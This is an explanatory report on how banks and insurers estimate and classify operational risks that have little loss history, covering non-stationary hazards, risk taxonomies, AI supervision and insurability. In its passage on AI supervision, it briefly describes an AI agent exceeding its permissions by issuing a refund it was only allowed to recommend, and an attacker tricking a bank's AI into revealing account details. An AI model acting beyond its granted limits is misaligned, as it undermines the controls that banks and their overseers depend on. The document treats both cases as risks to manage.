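Past losses can become less useful as evidence when the bank changes or when the hazard does. A hazard is non-stationary if its frequency or severity changes over time. Old data then describe a different hazard from the current one, so even a complete and accurate record can lead to wrong predictions.

Suppose the rate of a hazard doubles every T years and is λ events a year today. Then s years ago it was λ × 2^(−s/T). Averaging this over the past ten years gives

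average rate = λ × (T / (10 ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−10/T)).

Dividing today's rate by this average shows how far the average falls short:

today's rate / ten-year average = (10 ln 2 / T) / (1 − 2^(−10/T)).

A bank holds capital against next year's losses, by which time the rate will have risen further. The table gives both comparisons.

| Rate doubles every | Today's rate, as a multiple of the ten-year average | Next year's average rate, as a multiple of the ten-year average |
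|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 7 | 10 |
| 4 months | 21 | 70 |

If losses double every five years, a ten-year average will understate future losses, but a cautious margin could cover the gap. If they double every four months, nearly nine-tenths of the decade's losses fall in the last year, and the average is of no use.

Delays in recording losses make the error larger. Suppose the loss rate doubles every five years. With no delay, the ten-year average understates today's rate by a factor of about 1.8. If every loss takes six years to reach the accounts, similar to the median delay in Sands and colleagues' data, the factor rises to about 4.2.

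A clean record is also weaker evidence when the hazard is growing. If a hazard doubles every year, ten years without an event rule out only current rates above about 2.1 events a year, compared with 0.3 for a steady hazard, because in most of those years the rate was too low for an event to be likely.

A ten-year average can also overstate the current rate. If the rate has been halving every five years, the average is more than double the current rate, and a bank that has fixed its problems keeps holding capital for them.

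### What it costs to correct for change

Losses can rise just because a bank does more business. A bank that processes twice as many payments will make about twice as many mistakes, even if each payment is as safe as before. Dividing losses by the number of payments corrects for this without discarding any data. It doesn't correct for changes in the risk of each payment. Analysts have three main methods for that, all of which reduce the amount of usable data.

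The simplest correction is to give recent losses more weight. An analyst chooses a half-life, h, so that a loss from h years ago counts half as much as one from today. If the loss rate doubles every T years, the weighted average over a long record understates today's rate by a factor of 1 + h/T. When the doubling time and the half-life are both one year, the estimate is half the true rate, compared with one-seventh without the weighting.

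However long the record is, this weighting makes the estimate only as precise as one from about 2.9 half-lives of equally weighted data. For a cell with 25 losses a year, a one-year half-life leaves the equivalent of 72 losses instead of the 250 in a ten-year record, which widens the 95% margin of error on the rate from about 12% to 23%. Reducing the understatement to 10% would require a half-life of about five weeks, leaving the equivalent of three and a half months of data.

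A trend model keeps the old data and estimates how fast the rate is changing. A common version assumes that the rate at time t is e^(a + bt) and finds the values of a and b that best fit the yearly counts. The analyst has to estimate the slope as well as the level, and an error in the slope has the most effect at the end of the record, where the analyst needs the estimate. When the true trend is close to flat, an estimate of today's rate from ten years of data has four times the variance of one that assumes a constant rate, so it is only as precise as a constant-rate estimate from two and a half years of data.

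When losses are rare, the slope is very uncertain. If a bank has had one loss of a certain kind each year for ten years, the best estimate is a constant rate, but the data are also consistent with a rate that doubles about every three years. The model also assumes that the trend will continue.

Change-point tests suit a hazard that shifts suddenly, for instance when a bank installs a new system. The analyst splits the record at each possible date, fits one rate to the years before it and another to the years after, and checks whether two rates fit much better than one. If they do, the analyst uses only the losses after the change to estimate the current rate.

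It takes many losses to detect a change in how often they occur. If a hazard goes from one loss a year to two, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about nine years at the new rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if the analyst knew the old rate and the date of the possible change. With 25 losses a year, the same doubling would show up in about four months. Changes therefore take longest to detect in the large, rare losses that matter most for capital.

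Curti and Migueis' results suggest estimating the frequency of ordinary bank losses from the last year or so and their severity from a longer period. Pooling banks' records can also make up for using a short period, but only if the hazard is changing in the same way at all of them.

### Ransomware and replaced AI models

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Attackers look for new weaknesses as firms fix old ones, so the hazard can grow quickly and then shrink. Suppose an insurer receives 10 ransomware claims one year, then 20, 40 and 80 in the next three. A plain average predicts 37.5 claims for the fifth year. An average that gives each year half the weight of the year after it predicts about 57, and a trend model that assumes claims will keep doubling predicts 160.

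Then policyholders improve their backups, the police break up a large gang, and the insurer receives 40 claims in the fifth year. The plain average came closest, but only by accident. If the growth had continued, the average would have been too low by a factor of more than four. The insurer could not have known from the first four years of data whether the growth would continue.

A change-point test would detect the fall almost immediately because the counts are large. The insurer would then have one year of relevant data, with a margin of error of about 31% if the claims were independent. It would also need to check whether the attackers had switched to fewer but richer victims, since that could raise the cost of claims even as their number fell.

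An AI system raises a further problem when its supplier replaces the underlying model. Suppose a bank's payment system has run on AI models for five years without a serious error, and the supplier has replaced the model every six months. If all ten models behave alike, all five years count, and the record rules out rates above 0.6 serious errors a year. If each new model behaves differently, only the last six months count, and the upper bound rises to six a year. The tenfold difference comes entirely from a judgement about how similar the models are, as it did with the new X-ray contrast agent.

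Weighting and trend models do not settle that judgement, because they assume that a hazard changes gradually or along a steady path, whereas a new AI model can remove some faults and introduce others on the same day. Analysts can use a change-point test to look for a shift at the date of replacement, but with six months between replacements, the next model will usually arrive before there are enough losses for the test to give an answer.

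The bank can run old payments through the new model before using it, a test it can't do with storms or burglars. If the model handles 30,000 of them without an error, the 3/n rule puts its error rate at no more than one in 10,000 for payments of that kind. At a million payments a year, that still allows up to 100 errors. The bound also covers only situations that appear in the old data, and it does not limit the size of an error. If the bank trusts the new model with larger payments than the old one, the largest possible loss rises on the day of the replacement, before the new model has any record.

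## How cyber, conduct and model risk entered bank risk lists

When a bank hands work to an AI system, it has to decide where the system's failures belong on its risk list. Banks faced the same question with three hazards that now have their own headings at many large firms. Cyber risk comes from attacks on computer systems, conduct risk from staff who mistreat customers or corrupt a market, and model risk from relying on a calculation that is wrong or misused.

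### Their places in the Basel table

The Basel Committee divides each of its seven event types into categories and gives examples for each category. Cyber, conduct and model risk appear only among those categories and examples.

| Hazard | Event type | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | External fraud | Systems security | Hacking damage |
| Conduct | Clients, products and business practices | Suitability, disclosure and fiduciary | Aggressive sales |
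| Conduct | Clients, products and business practices | Improper business or market practices | Market manipulation |
| Model | Clients, products and business practices | Product flaws | Model errors |
| Model | Execution, delivery and process management | Transaction capture, execution and maintenance | Model or system misoperation |

These entries date from Basel II in 2004, so banks had all three hazards on a list by then. But banks usually don't put anyone in charge of a hazard at the third level of a table or total its losses separately. To find out what weak computer security has cost it, a bank has to look under external fraud for hacking, under clients, products and business practices for breaches of privacy, and under execution for staff who gave someone unapproved access to an account.

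Conduct losses were too large to overlook. In their data on American banks, Curti and Migueis attribute $180 billion of losses to the event type "clients, products and business practices". They put the cost of improper mortgage lending, securitisation and foreclosure before the financial crisis at tens of billions of dollars. The event type also covers product defects and model errors, so the $180 billion is not a measure of misconduct alone.

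### Conduct: payment protection insurance and LIBOR

British banks sold payment protection insurance (PPI) to cover repayments if borrowers fell ill or lost their jobs. Many buyers could never have claimed, for example because they were self-employed, and some did not know they had bought it. Citizens Advice, a charity, made a formal complaint to the Office of Fair Trading in September 2005. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, began fining sellers the next year, but the fines were small.

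In August 2010 the regulator set out how firms should reassess past sales, and the banks' trade association went to court to stop it. The banks lost in April 2011, and Lloyds set aside £3.2 billion within weeks. Firms eventually paid customers about £38 billion.

For years, a bank's loss history would have understated the risk of selling payment protection insurance (PPI). Each policy added to the bank's income, and there was little to record as a loss until the bank had to compensate customers. The harm was already widespread in 2005, but banks recorded most of the losses only after the regulator had forced them to pay.

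An early warning about LIBOR came in April 2008, when the Wall Street Journal reported doubts about whether banks were submitting honest figures for the benchmark. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million. Later settlements by other banks brought the total to roughly $9 billion.

In April 2013 a new British regulator, the FCA, took over the supervision of conduct, and running LIBOR became a regulated activity. Since March 2016, banks have had to make named senior managers responsible for the main parts of the business, and regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Banks also reviewed products more carefully before selling them, changed how they paid sales staff and monitored traders' messages.

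Banks still did not agree on how to classify conduct. In 2018 ORX's *Developing an industry risk taxonomy* reported a survey of 44 large financial firms. Some used conduct as a risk category, while others treated it as a theme that could apply to losses in any category.

### Model risk: guidance before the London Whale

In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank supervisor, issued guidance on credit scoring models. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published much broader guidance on models, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed.

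JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" loss came a year later. The nickname referred to a trader in the bank's Chief Investment Office in London. The office had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. In January 2012 it exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. The bank then approved a new model that cut the estimate by about half.

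Staff ran the model partly by copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made prices look less volatile than they were. The positions eventually lost about $6.2 billion. The office chose the trades, but the model allowed it to keep adding to them while the reported risk was within the limit.

JPMorgan had guidance to follow and a team that reviewed models, but these controls for a known hazard did not work well enough, so a missing risk category does not explain the loss. Citigroup also had controls for a known hazard that failed to stop its mistyped order.

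The loss is also hard to find in a record organised by the Basel table. A bank could enter it under execution, because staff misused a model, or under internal fraud, which includes deliberately misstating the value of a position. American prosecutors accused two of the traders of doing that, though they later dropped the case. Either way, the loss would not appear under "model errors". ORX lists model risk among the "previously elusive risks" whose prevalence and cost its members should now be able to assess better.

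On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The agencies define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic, but a value-at-risk model would count because it applies statistical theory.

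The agencies keep effective challenge and describe three parts of validation:

- Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data.
- They compare its output with what actually happened.
- They keep monitoring it as the bank's products, customers and markets change.

Supervisors also want banks to assess models together, since several can fail at once if they share data or assumptions. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

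### Cyber: from Citibank to Bangladesh Bank

Thieves used computers to steal from banks long before banks listed cyber risk as a separate category. In 1994 a hacker in Russia moved about $10 million out of Citibank customers' accounts, and the bank recovered all but about $400,000.

In January 2015 thieves took about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador by sending false instructions over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. SWIFT did not learn of the theft until 2016. By then, hackers had used a similar method against Bangladesh's central bank. In February 2016 they ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer nearly $1 billion from the central bank's account there. Most of the transfers failed, but $81 million reached the Philippines, and the central bank recovered only a small part of it.

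Banco del Austro had a loss event more than a year before the Bangladesh theft, but other banks did not know about it and so could not learn from it. Pooled loss data would have helped them little, because such data leave out how a loss happened.

After the Bangladesh theft, SWIFT made a set of security controls compulsory for its users. In 2017 New York's financial regulator began requiring firms to appoint a chief information security officer, a role that many large banks already had. The European Union went further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which it adopted in 2022 and has applied since January 2025.

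DORA makes a bank's board ultimately responsible for technology risk. Banks must report major incidents, test their systems and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The most important banks must also have testers imitate real attackers at least every three years. European supervisors oversee the suppliers that matter most to the financial system, because one software failure can hit many banks.

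Some supervisors had acted earlier. The Bank of England launched its own programme of simulated attacks in 2014, two years before the Bangladesh theft.

### How long the lists took to change

By 2018, nine in ten firms in ORX's survey used more than the Basel event types. Many had begun by adding more detailed categories beneath those types. Firms that had moved well beyond them typically had about twice as many top-level categories. ORX used firms' own lists to publish a common list, with separate headings for conduct, model risk, and information security (including cyber).

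The finished taxonomy followed in 2019, with 16 risks at the top level and 61 below them. Carrivick, Bishop and colleagues built it from the risk lists of 58 financial institutions and checked it against two more (*An emergent taxonomy for operational risk*).

The table measures the delay up to the 2018 list.

| Case | Early warning | Loss that forced attention | Major supervisory text | Warning to heading | Loss to heading |
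|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct: PPI | 2005 | 2011 | 2010 | 13 years | 7 years |
| Conduct: LIBOR | 2008 | 2012 | 2013 | 10 years | 6 years |
| Model risk | 1997 | 2012 | 2011 | 21 years | 6 years |
| Cyber | 1994 | 2016 | 2022 | 24 years | 2 years |

These delays are rough estimates. Individual banks changed their lists before ORX published a common one, and the length of each delay depends heavily on which event is treated as the first warning. Measuring the cyber delay from the theft in Ecuador instead of the one at Citibank shortens it from 24 years to three. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the warnings that came true.

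In all three cases, some bank had suffered losses before the industry agreed on a heading for the risk. This supports, in a weak sense, the claim sometimes made in risk management that lists change only after losses. Model risk comes closest to a counterexample, because supervisors issued broad guidance before the London Whale, but banks had already lost money through faulty models, including models of mortgage securities before the financial crisis. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, especially since all three hazards did eventually get headings.

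However, the Basel list still has the same seven event types, even after one of them accounted for $180 billion of American losses. ORX attributes the new headings to changes in regulation, business models and digitisation. It also points out that the Basel types were designed mainly for measuring financial losses and capital, whereas banks increasingly wanted lists that helped them manage risks.

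Change is also slow because banks use their risk taxonomies in self-assessments, reports, scenario analysis and sometimes the structure of their committees, and a new category means changing all of these. According to ORX, "the case for change has to be incredibly robust." Guidance and tests are easier to introduce, which helps explain why supervisors could act on models in 2011 and on cyber attacks in 2014 without waiting for a new category.

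A new heading also starts without a loss history of its own. Staff have to decide which old losses belong under it, often from short descriptions written for another purpose. Many firms had used the new headings internally for years before ORX added its taxonomy to the loss data that banks and insurers share.

### Where banks put their own use of AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, a US bank supervisor, issued a framework for its examiners on AI, which federal agencies now call "Super Intelligence". Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that examiners should not treat it as a distinct risk category and that banks do not need a separate risk appetite for it. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) lists existing categories that should cover it, including operational, compliance,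 credit, model, cyber, privacy and third-party risk.

In this approach, AI is a possible cause of losses in many categories. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to answer customers' questions. If the system quotes the wrong fee, the bank has a conduct or compliance problem. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC specifically warns about invented statements on fees, rates and account status. If an attacker tricks the system into revealing account details, the loss belongs under cyber risk. If the supplier replaces the underlying model and the answers get worse, the bank has a supplier problem.

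The Federal Reserve and the other agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April guidance on model risk because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, code or images, and agentic AI takes actions with little human supervision. The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced the agencies' plans to request information on banks' use of AI. The November framework is the OCC's own and covers only the banks it supervises.

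Canada's bank supervisor, by contrast, counts AI and machine-learning methods as models in its revised guideline on model risk, published in September 2025 and due to take effect in May 2027. Singapore's central bank proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, covering generative AI and AI agents. A bank operating in all three countries may therefore have to describe the same system differently to each supervisor.

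Supervisors are also questioning banks directly. In June 2026, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that American examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions checks, and to say whether they had "kill switches". In October 2026, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

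The OCC's framework gives banks a way to rank AI systems that have no loss history. The Legal 500 describes four tiers, based on factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts and how sensitive its data are. Real-time credit decisions are in the top tier. The OCC notes that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank can score these factors before anything has gone wrong because they describe how bad a failure could be and how hard it would be to stop, but they do not show how often failures will happen.

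Treating AI as a cause of losses lets the bank use controls and risk owners it already has, and avoids entering the same loss under both AI and conduct. But losses from AI could then be scattered across the record, as cyber losses were. If a fault in one supplier's model causes a few bad loans, some wrong fees and a privacy breach, three managers may each see a small problem without realizing that the problems share a cause.

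European regulators have a partial remedy. According to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025), the European Banking Authority kept the seven Basel event types, added 26 categories below them and created labels, including one for cyber, that banks can attach to a loss of any type. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the rules came into force on 23 September 2026.

One loss can carry several labels. Under the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../...* (2026), losses in one of the categories under clients, products and business practices always get both the "Model Risk" and "Legal Risk – Misconduct" labels. But banks can use "Model Risk" in only three of the 26 categories, and none of those is for fraud or system failures, so the label will not capture every loss to which a model contributed.

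WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* quotes experts who think such labels could help banks track AI. A bank could add an AI label to its records without changing its main categories, then total the labelled losses and look for a common supplier or fault. It would need to apply the label consistently, including when AI contributed to a person's error.

Labeling losses is useful only once losses have occurred, but the OCC's framework offers an earlier source of evidence. As Mayer Brown explains, a bank may document what an AI system can do, which data it can use and when a person must approve its actions. The OCC suggests that the bank may treat anything outside those limits as a control failure, even if the result was reasonable. For example, if an AI agent that is only permitted to recommend refunds issues a correct one, the bank loses nothing it did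 not owe, but it has an incident to record and investigate.

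## How organisations look for risks that have not yet caused a loss

Many insurers and some banks run an emerging-risk process to find hazards before they cause a loss. The process turns scattered hints about a new hazard into a listed risk with a rating and an owner. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, which means it insures other insurers, has published some of its findings since 2013 in reports called SONAR, short for "Systematic Observation of Notions Associated with Risk".

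### From a signal to an owner

Swiss Re starts with its own underwriters, client managers, risk experts and other staff, who post what they have noticed on an internal platform, according to its *SONAR* page. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss-based body that advises companies and governments, sets out the later steps in *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance Appendix* (2015).

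Swiss Re puts each signal through two filters. In the first, it assesses how new the hazard is, how good the evidence is, what experts and the public think of it, where it applies and how soon it could matter. In the second, it assesses which lines of insurance the hazard would affect, how large the combined losses could become and whether anyone can control the hazard. A central team then writes a short account of how each remaining signal could lead to losses or new business. A manager in the affected business then takes over and may study the risk further, design a product for it, change policy terms or exclude it.

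Suppose a bank runs a similar process, and an employee reports that a software supplier will soon let its AI agent pay invoices without a person's approval. The signal passes the first filter because the product is new and only months away, and the second because thousands of the bank's business customers use that supplier. The team describes how a criminal could find a forged invoice that the agent accepts and, in one afternoon, send it to every customer who uses the agent. The head of payments can then examine something specific, such as how much an agent can pay out in an hour.

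The next step is to score the risks. Swiss Re's *SONAR 2025* (2025) rates eight of them by impact and by how soon they could materialise:

| Timing | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short term | Extreme heat; deepfakes and disinformation | Fungi; new healthcare technology | Drones |
| Medium term | None | Plastics litigation; gaps in workforce skills | Ultra-processed foods |

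Swiss Re gives no probabilities. The CRO Forum, a group of insurers' chief risk officers, also rates risks coarsely, as low, medium or high, in an annual radar that looks five years ahead and beyond, according to Insurance Insider's *CRO Forum adds biodiversity, mental health and inequality to risk radar*. The forum also studies single topics, such as space-related risks in a November 2025 report listed by Allianz Commercial. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Swiss Re has drawn on the forum's work for SONAR, so a risk on both lists may have only one source.

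Organisations have good reason to leave out probabilities. IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) warns that early estimates of likelihood or impact can mislead because people know too little about the hazard. But IRGC also acknowledges that filtering signals requires some assumption about likelihood. A team that drops a signal as far-fetched has made an unrecorded estimate of its probability.

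### From a list to a decision

IRGC gives six ways to respond to a risk on the list. In the example, the bank could press the supplier to keep human approval, block payments by agents until it has tested them, or cap what an agent can spend. It could also change its risk appetite, treat the problem as ordinary payment fraud once it understands it well enough, or do nothing. IRGC recommends that a "conductor" run the process, which is a different job from owning any one risk.

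In October 2023 ISO published ISO/TS 31050, which adds guidance on emerging risks to its general guideline on risk management. The broker WTW's *ISO 31050 introducing the risk intelligence cycle for emerging risks* (2024) emphasises a cycle in which an organisation keeps gathering and interpreting information as a risk develops. The IRGC and ISO documents are both advisory.

Insurers also have a legal duty to look ahead. In its Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), an insurer works out how much capital it needs for its particular risks and business plans, including risks that the standard capital formula leaves out. European insurers must do this at least once a year and after any significant change in their risks. An insurer can describe a hazard in words if it can't reliably quantify it. The ORSA brings an emerging risk to the board's attention, but it does not itself set the capital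 requirement, and the board may decide to do nothing.

A firm is more likely to act if it has agreed in advance what would trigger action. Lloyd's of London, a market where groups called syndicates insure large and unusual risks, has such a trigger. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* for 2026 include eleven compulsory events: nine natural disasters, terrorism and cyber risks. Each syndicate estimates its losses from each event. According to Lloyd's guidance for 2026, if a syndicate has its own capital model, its losses before reinsurance should be no more than 80% of its capital plus forecast profit, and its losses after reinsurance no more than 30%.

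For a syndicate with £200 million of capital and forecast profit, the limits are £160 million before reinsurance and £60 million after it. If a new contract would raise its loss from a Florida windstorm to £170 million before reinsurance, the syndicate must turn down the contract or cut its exposure elsewhere. It can apply the limit without estimating how likely the storm is. The bank in the example could set a similar limit on the total AI agents can pay out in a day.

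Each syndicate must also devise two scenarios for large losses that the other scenarios do not cover. These are the natural place to include a hazard with no loss record, but the limits do not apply to them if the syndicate has its own model. From 2027, Lloyd's will at least require a written description of both. Lloyd's is also adding scenarios to its own list. *Political Risk, Credit & Financial Contingencies Business Panel* (2026), from the LMA, the association of firms that manage the syndicates, reports work on scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop".

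### How a workshop produces a frequency and a loss

Lloyd's specifies an event and asks what it would cost. In scenario analysis, banks usually estimate the event's frequency as well. At the bank that has never lost its main data centre, for example, a facilitator would bring together the people who run the centre, the businesses that rely on it and a risk specialist. They would read about outages at other firms, agree on a sequence of events and work out the costs, such as compensation, overtime and lost fees.

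The group settles on three numbers. It expects such an outage once in 50 years, puts the typical loss at $40 million, and thinks one outage in ten would cost more than $200 million. Analysts fit a lognormal distribution to the two loss figures and look for K, the 99.9% annual loss. With one outage every 50 years,

0.02 × P(X > K) = 0.001, so P(X > K) = 0.05.

K is therefore the loss that one outage in twenty would exceed, which the fitted curve puts at about $316 million. The answer is very sensitive to the group's opinions:

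| Frequency | Loss that one outage in ten exceeds | 99.9% annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | $200m | $316m |
| Once in 100 years | $200m | $200m |
| Once in 50 years | $400m | $768m |

Nobody at the bank has seen such an outage, so the participants have little basis for judging whether the worst one in ten would cost $200 million or $400 million.

Under the Advanced Measurement Approach, some banks added scenarios to their simulations as an extra source of losses. Another method treats expert opinion as data. If experts estimate that an outage happens once in 50 years, the analyst might give that estimate the same weight as 50 years of records with one outage. Ten further years without an outage would then lower the estimate to once in 60 years, while one outage in those ten years would raise it to once in 30. The analyst has to choose the weight, and if they trusted the experts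 less, the ten years of records would change the estimate more.

Banks still use scenarios in their own capital assessments, so errors in the estimates matter. One common error is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they see. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. A workshop that opens with the bank's largest recorded loss, say $30 million, gives participants an anchor that looks far more relevant than a number on a wheel. Recent events also skew estimates, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily recall an example.

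Participants may also have a stake in the result. If a high estimate raises the capital that the bank charges to a business, the head of that business has a reason to keep the estimate low. A security manager who wants a larger budget has the opposite incentive. Facilitators can collect written estimates before anyone speaks, bring in outsiders and record the reasons for each number. These steps help when participants make different mistakes, but do little when they all overlook the same thing.

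A bank can check its experts' estimates to some extent by looking at many scenarios together. If the experts rate each of 40 independent scenarios as a once-in-50-years event, the bank should see about eight events in a decade. If the ratings were right, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing 16 or more. Such a result would show that the experts as a group underestimate frequency, but not which scenarios they got wrong. The bank would also learn little about hazards unlike any of the 40 scenarios.

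### Starting from the firm's failure

A reverse stress test starts by assuming that the business has failed and works back to what could have caused it. British regulators have required banks and insurers to run these tests since 2010. A business may fail before its capital runs out, for example because customers withdraw their money or lenders refuse to renew its loans.

Suppose a bank could survive a loss of up to $2 billion, and an AI system approves 100,000 payments a day with an average value of $5,000. If a fault sent every payment to the wrong account and the bank recovered half the money, it would lose $250 million a day and fail after eight days. Staff compare payments with customers' instructions every evening, so they should stop the fault after one day. The bank would fail this way only if the evening check also missed the fault, which could happen if the bank had handed the check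 to the same AI system.

The bank has found a weakness without estimating how often the system fails, so the method is well suited to hazards with no loss history. It can even help with hazards that nobody has listed, because a bank can fail in fewer ways than there are causes of failure. A separate evening check, for example, limits the damage whether the cause is a software fault, a dishonest employee or an attack that nobody has thought of.

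A reverse stress test still depends on what people can imagine, and managers may choose a disaster so extreme that they feel free to ignore the result. The bank also needs some idea of how likely each failure is to decide how much to spend on preventing it, but it can leave that question until it knows which failures would be fatal.

Supervisors can also test how a firm responds to a crisis. In May 2026 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority ran a three-week live exercise for insurers, releasing new details of the scenario as it went on. LMA (2026) reports that the exercise was framed as a "fire drill" to see how well firms prepared and responded, rather than to check their models.

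### What the lists said about pandemics and AI

Infectious disease was on several prominent risk lists before 2020. Swiss Re's 2017 report listed 20 new emerging risks, with underestimated infectious diseases among the more distant ones, according to Insurance Journal (2017). Since 2008, the British government's public risk register had treated an influenza pandemic as one of the gravest risks to the country. In the World Economic Forum's annual survey, infectious disease ranked second by impact in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and tenth in January 2020. Ebola had dropped out of the news by then, though the danger of infectious disease had not obviously diminished.

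After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the body that drafts standard policies for American insurers wrote an exclusion for losses caused by viruses, and many insurers adopted it. But some British insurers sold policies for business interruption caused by disease that did not make clear whether they covered losses from a national lockdown. The UK Supreme Court ruled largely in favour of policyholders in January 2021.

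Few of the businesses that might have bought pandemic insurance did so. The broker Marsh and the reinsurer Munich Re launched a policy in 2018 and found almost no buyers. The organisers of the Wimbledon tennis championships, however, had bought pandemic cover for years and received a large payment when they cancelled the 2020 tournament.

Swiss Re had $3.9 billion of Covid-19 claims and reserves in 2020 and made a net loss of $878 million. It remained solvent, and the loss does not mean its process failed, because an insurer knowingly accepts some risks and holds capital to pay for them.

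The main failure before the pandemic was therefore that many firms did not act on a risk that had already been identified. Their incentives help explain why. A manager who stays in a job for three years has about a 6% chance of seeing a one-in-50-year event, so money spent on precautions has a 94% chance of looking wasted. IRGC advises firms to ensure that responsibility for emerging risks does not conflict with how they reward staff.

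The record on AI is more mixed. The AI risk named in the 2017 SONAR report was legislation affecting AI. In 2023 Swiss Re warned of hackers tampering with AI systems, according to COVER's *What if there was a shortcut through the Arctic*. The 2025 report discusses AI mainly in connection with deepfakes and workforce skills, and none of its eight headings is about AI systems that exceed their instructions. Swiss Re says its published themes do not cover all the emerging risks it faces, so a risk's absence from the report does not prove that its staff overlooked it.

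Before ChatGPT was released, banks were already checking machine-learning models for errors under the 2011 guidance on model risk. Fewer firms were ready for employees pasting confidential data into a public chatbot. JPMorgan and several other banks restricted the use of ChatGPT in early 2023, within months of its release. In a McKinsey survey that April, only 21% of respondents at organisations using AI said their employer had a policy on staff use of generative AI.

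An entry for "AI" on a risk list is therefore too broad to name these hazards. IRGC reports that the European Food Safety Authority similarly found in its own process that well-defined issues were more useful than vague threats, which decision-makers tend to regard as unrelated to their objectives.

AI has since risen from tenth place among business concerns in 2025 to second in 2026 in a survey of 3,338 risk experts, according to Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026). Insurance supervisors are also watching how AI affects insurers' resilience to cyber attacks, according to IAIS's *Global Insurance Market Report 2026 mid-year update* (2026). Many firms were already using AI by then, so neither the ranking nor the supervisors' attention gave much early warning.

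Wider scanning, outside experts and reverse stress tests can help a firm identify a hazard it has missed. If the firm has already identified the hazard but failed to act on it, a longer list of risks will not help. The firm needs to give the hazard an owner, a budget and a trigger for action.

It is hard to tell how well any of these processes work. An annual report that lists 20 risks would produce 200 entries in ten years, and a few would probably come true even if the selection were poor. Successes are also hard to recognise. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the millennium bug, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

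Swiss Re told IRGC that showing the value of an emerging-risk process through the losses it avoids is extremely difficult. IRGC suggests judging the quality of the process instead, but a firm could score well on that test by keeping careful records of risks it never acts on. A stricter test would be to record what the firm changed in response to each risk, and to check later whether the risks it rated high and near caused more losses than those it rated low and distant.

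## How insurers covered terrorism and cyber attacks without a loss history

Once an insurer has identified a new hazard, it has to decide whether to sell cover against it. The actuary Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for this decision in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). Hammond points out in *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* that the criteria overlap. Only some of them depend on a loss history.

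| Criterion | What the insurer looks for | Does it need a loss history? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and outside the policyholder's control | Partly |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the largest loss | No, if policies cap what it pays |
| Average loss | The typical loss is moderate | Yes |
| Loss exposure | Losses are frequent enough for yearly totals to be steady | Yes |
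| Information asymmetry | Policyholders cannot hide their risks or become careless | Partly |
| Premium | The price covers the losses and buyers can afford it | Yes |
| Cover limits | Buyers accept the caps on what the insurer pays | No |
| Public policy | The cover does not reward harmful conduct | No |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | No |

Without a record, an insurer can still cap its payments, inspect its customers and exclude the worst events. It struggles to set a price.

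*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses the criteria for insurability to six, including independence of losses. Terrorism and cyber attacks both create accumulation risk, the risk that one event triggers claims from many policyholders at once.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than about $124 million only once in a century. If all the claims instead come from a single event with a 1% annual probability, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. There is a 90% chance that ten years of records would show no claims.

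### Terrorism cover before and after 11 September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies without charging for it. Insured losses from the attacks exceeded $50 billion in 2020 dollars, according to Webel's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2022). Business interruption made up 34% of these losses, property damage 30% and liability 23%, so one event caused losses in several lines of insurance that insurers usually priced separately.

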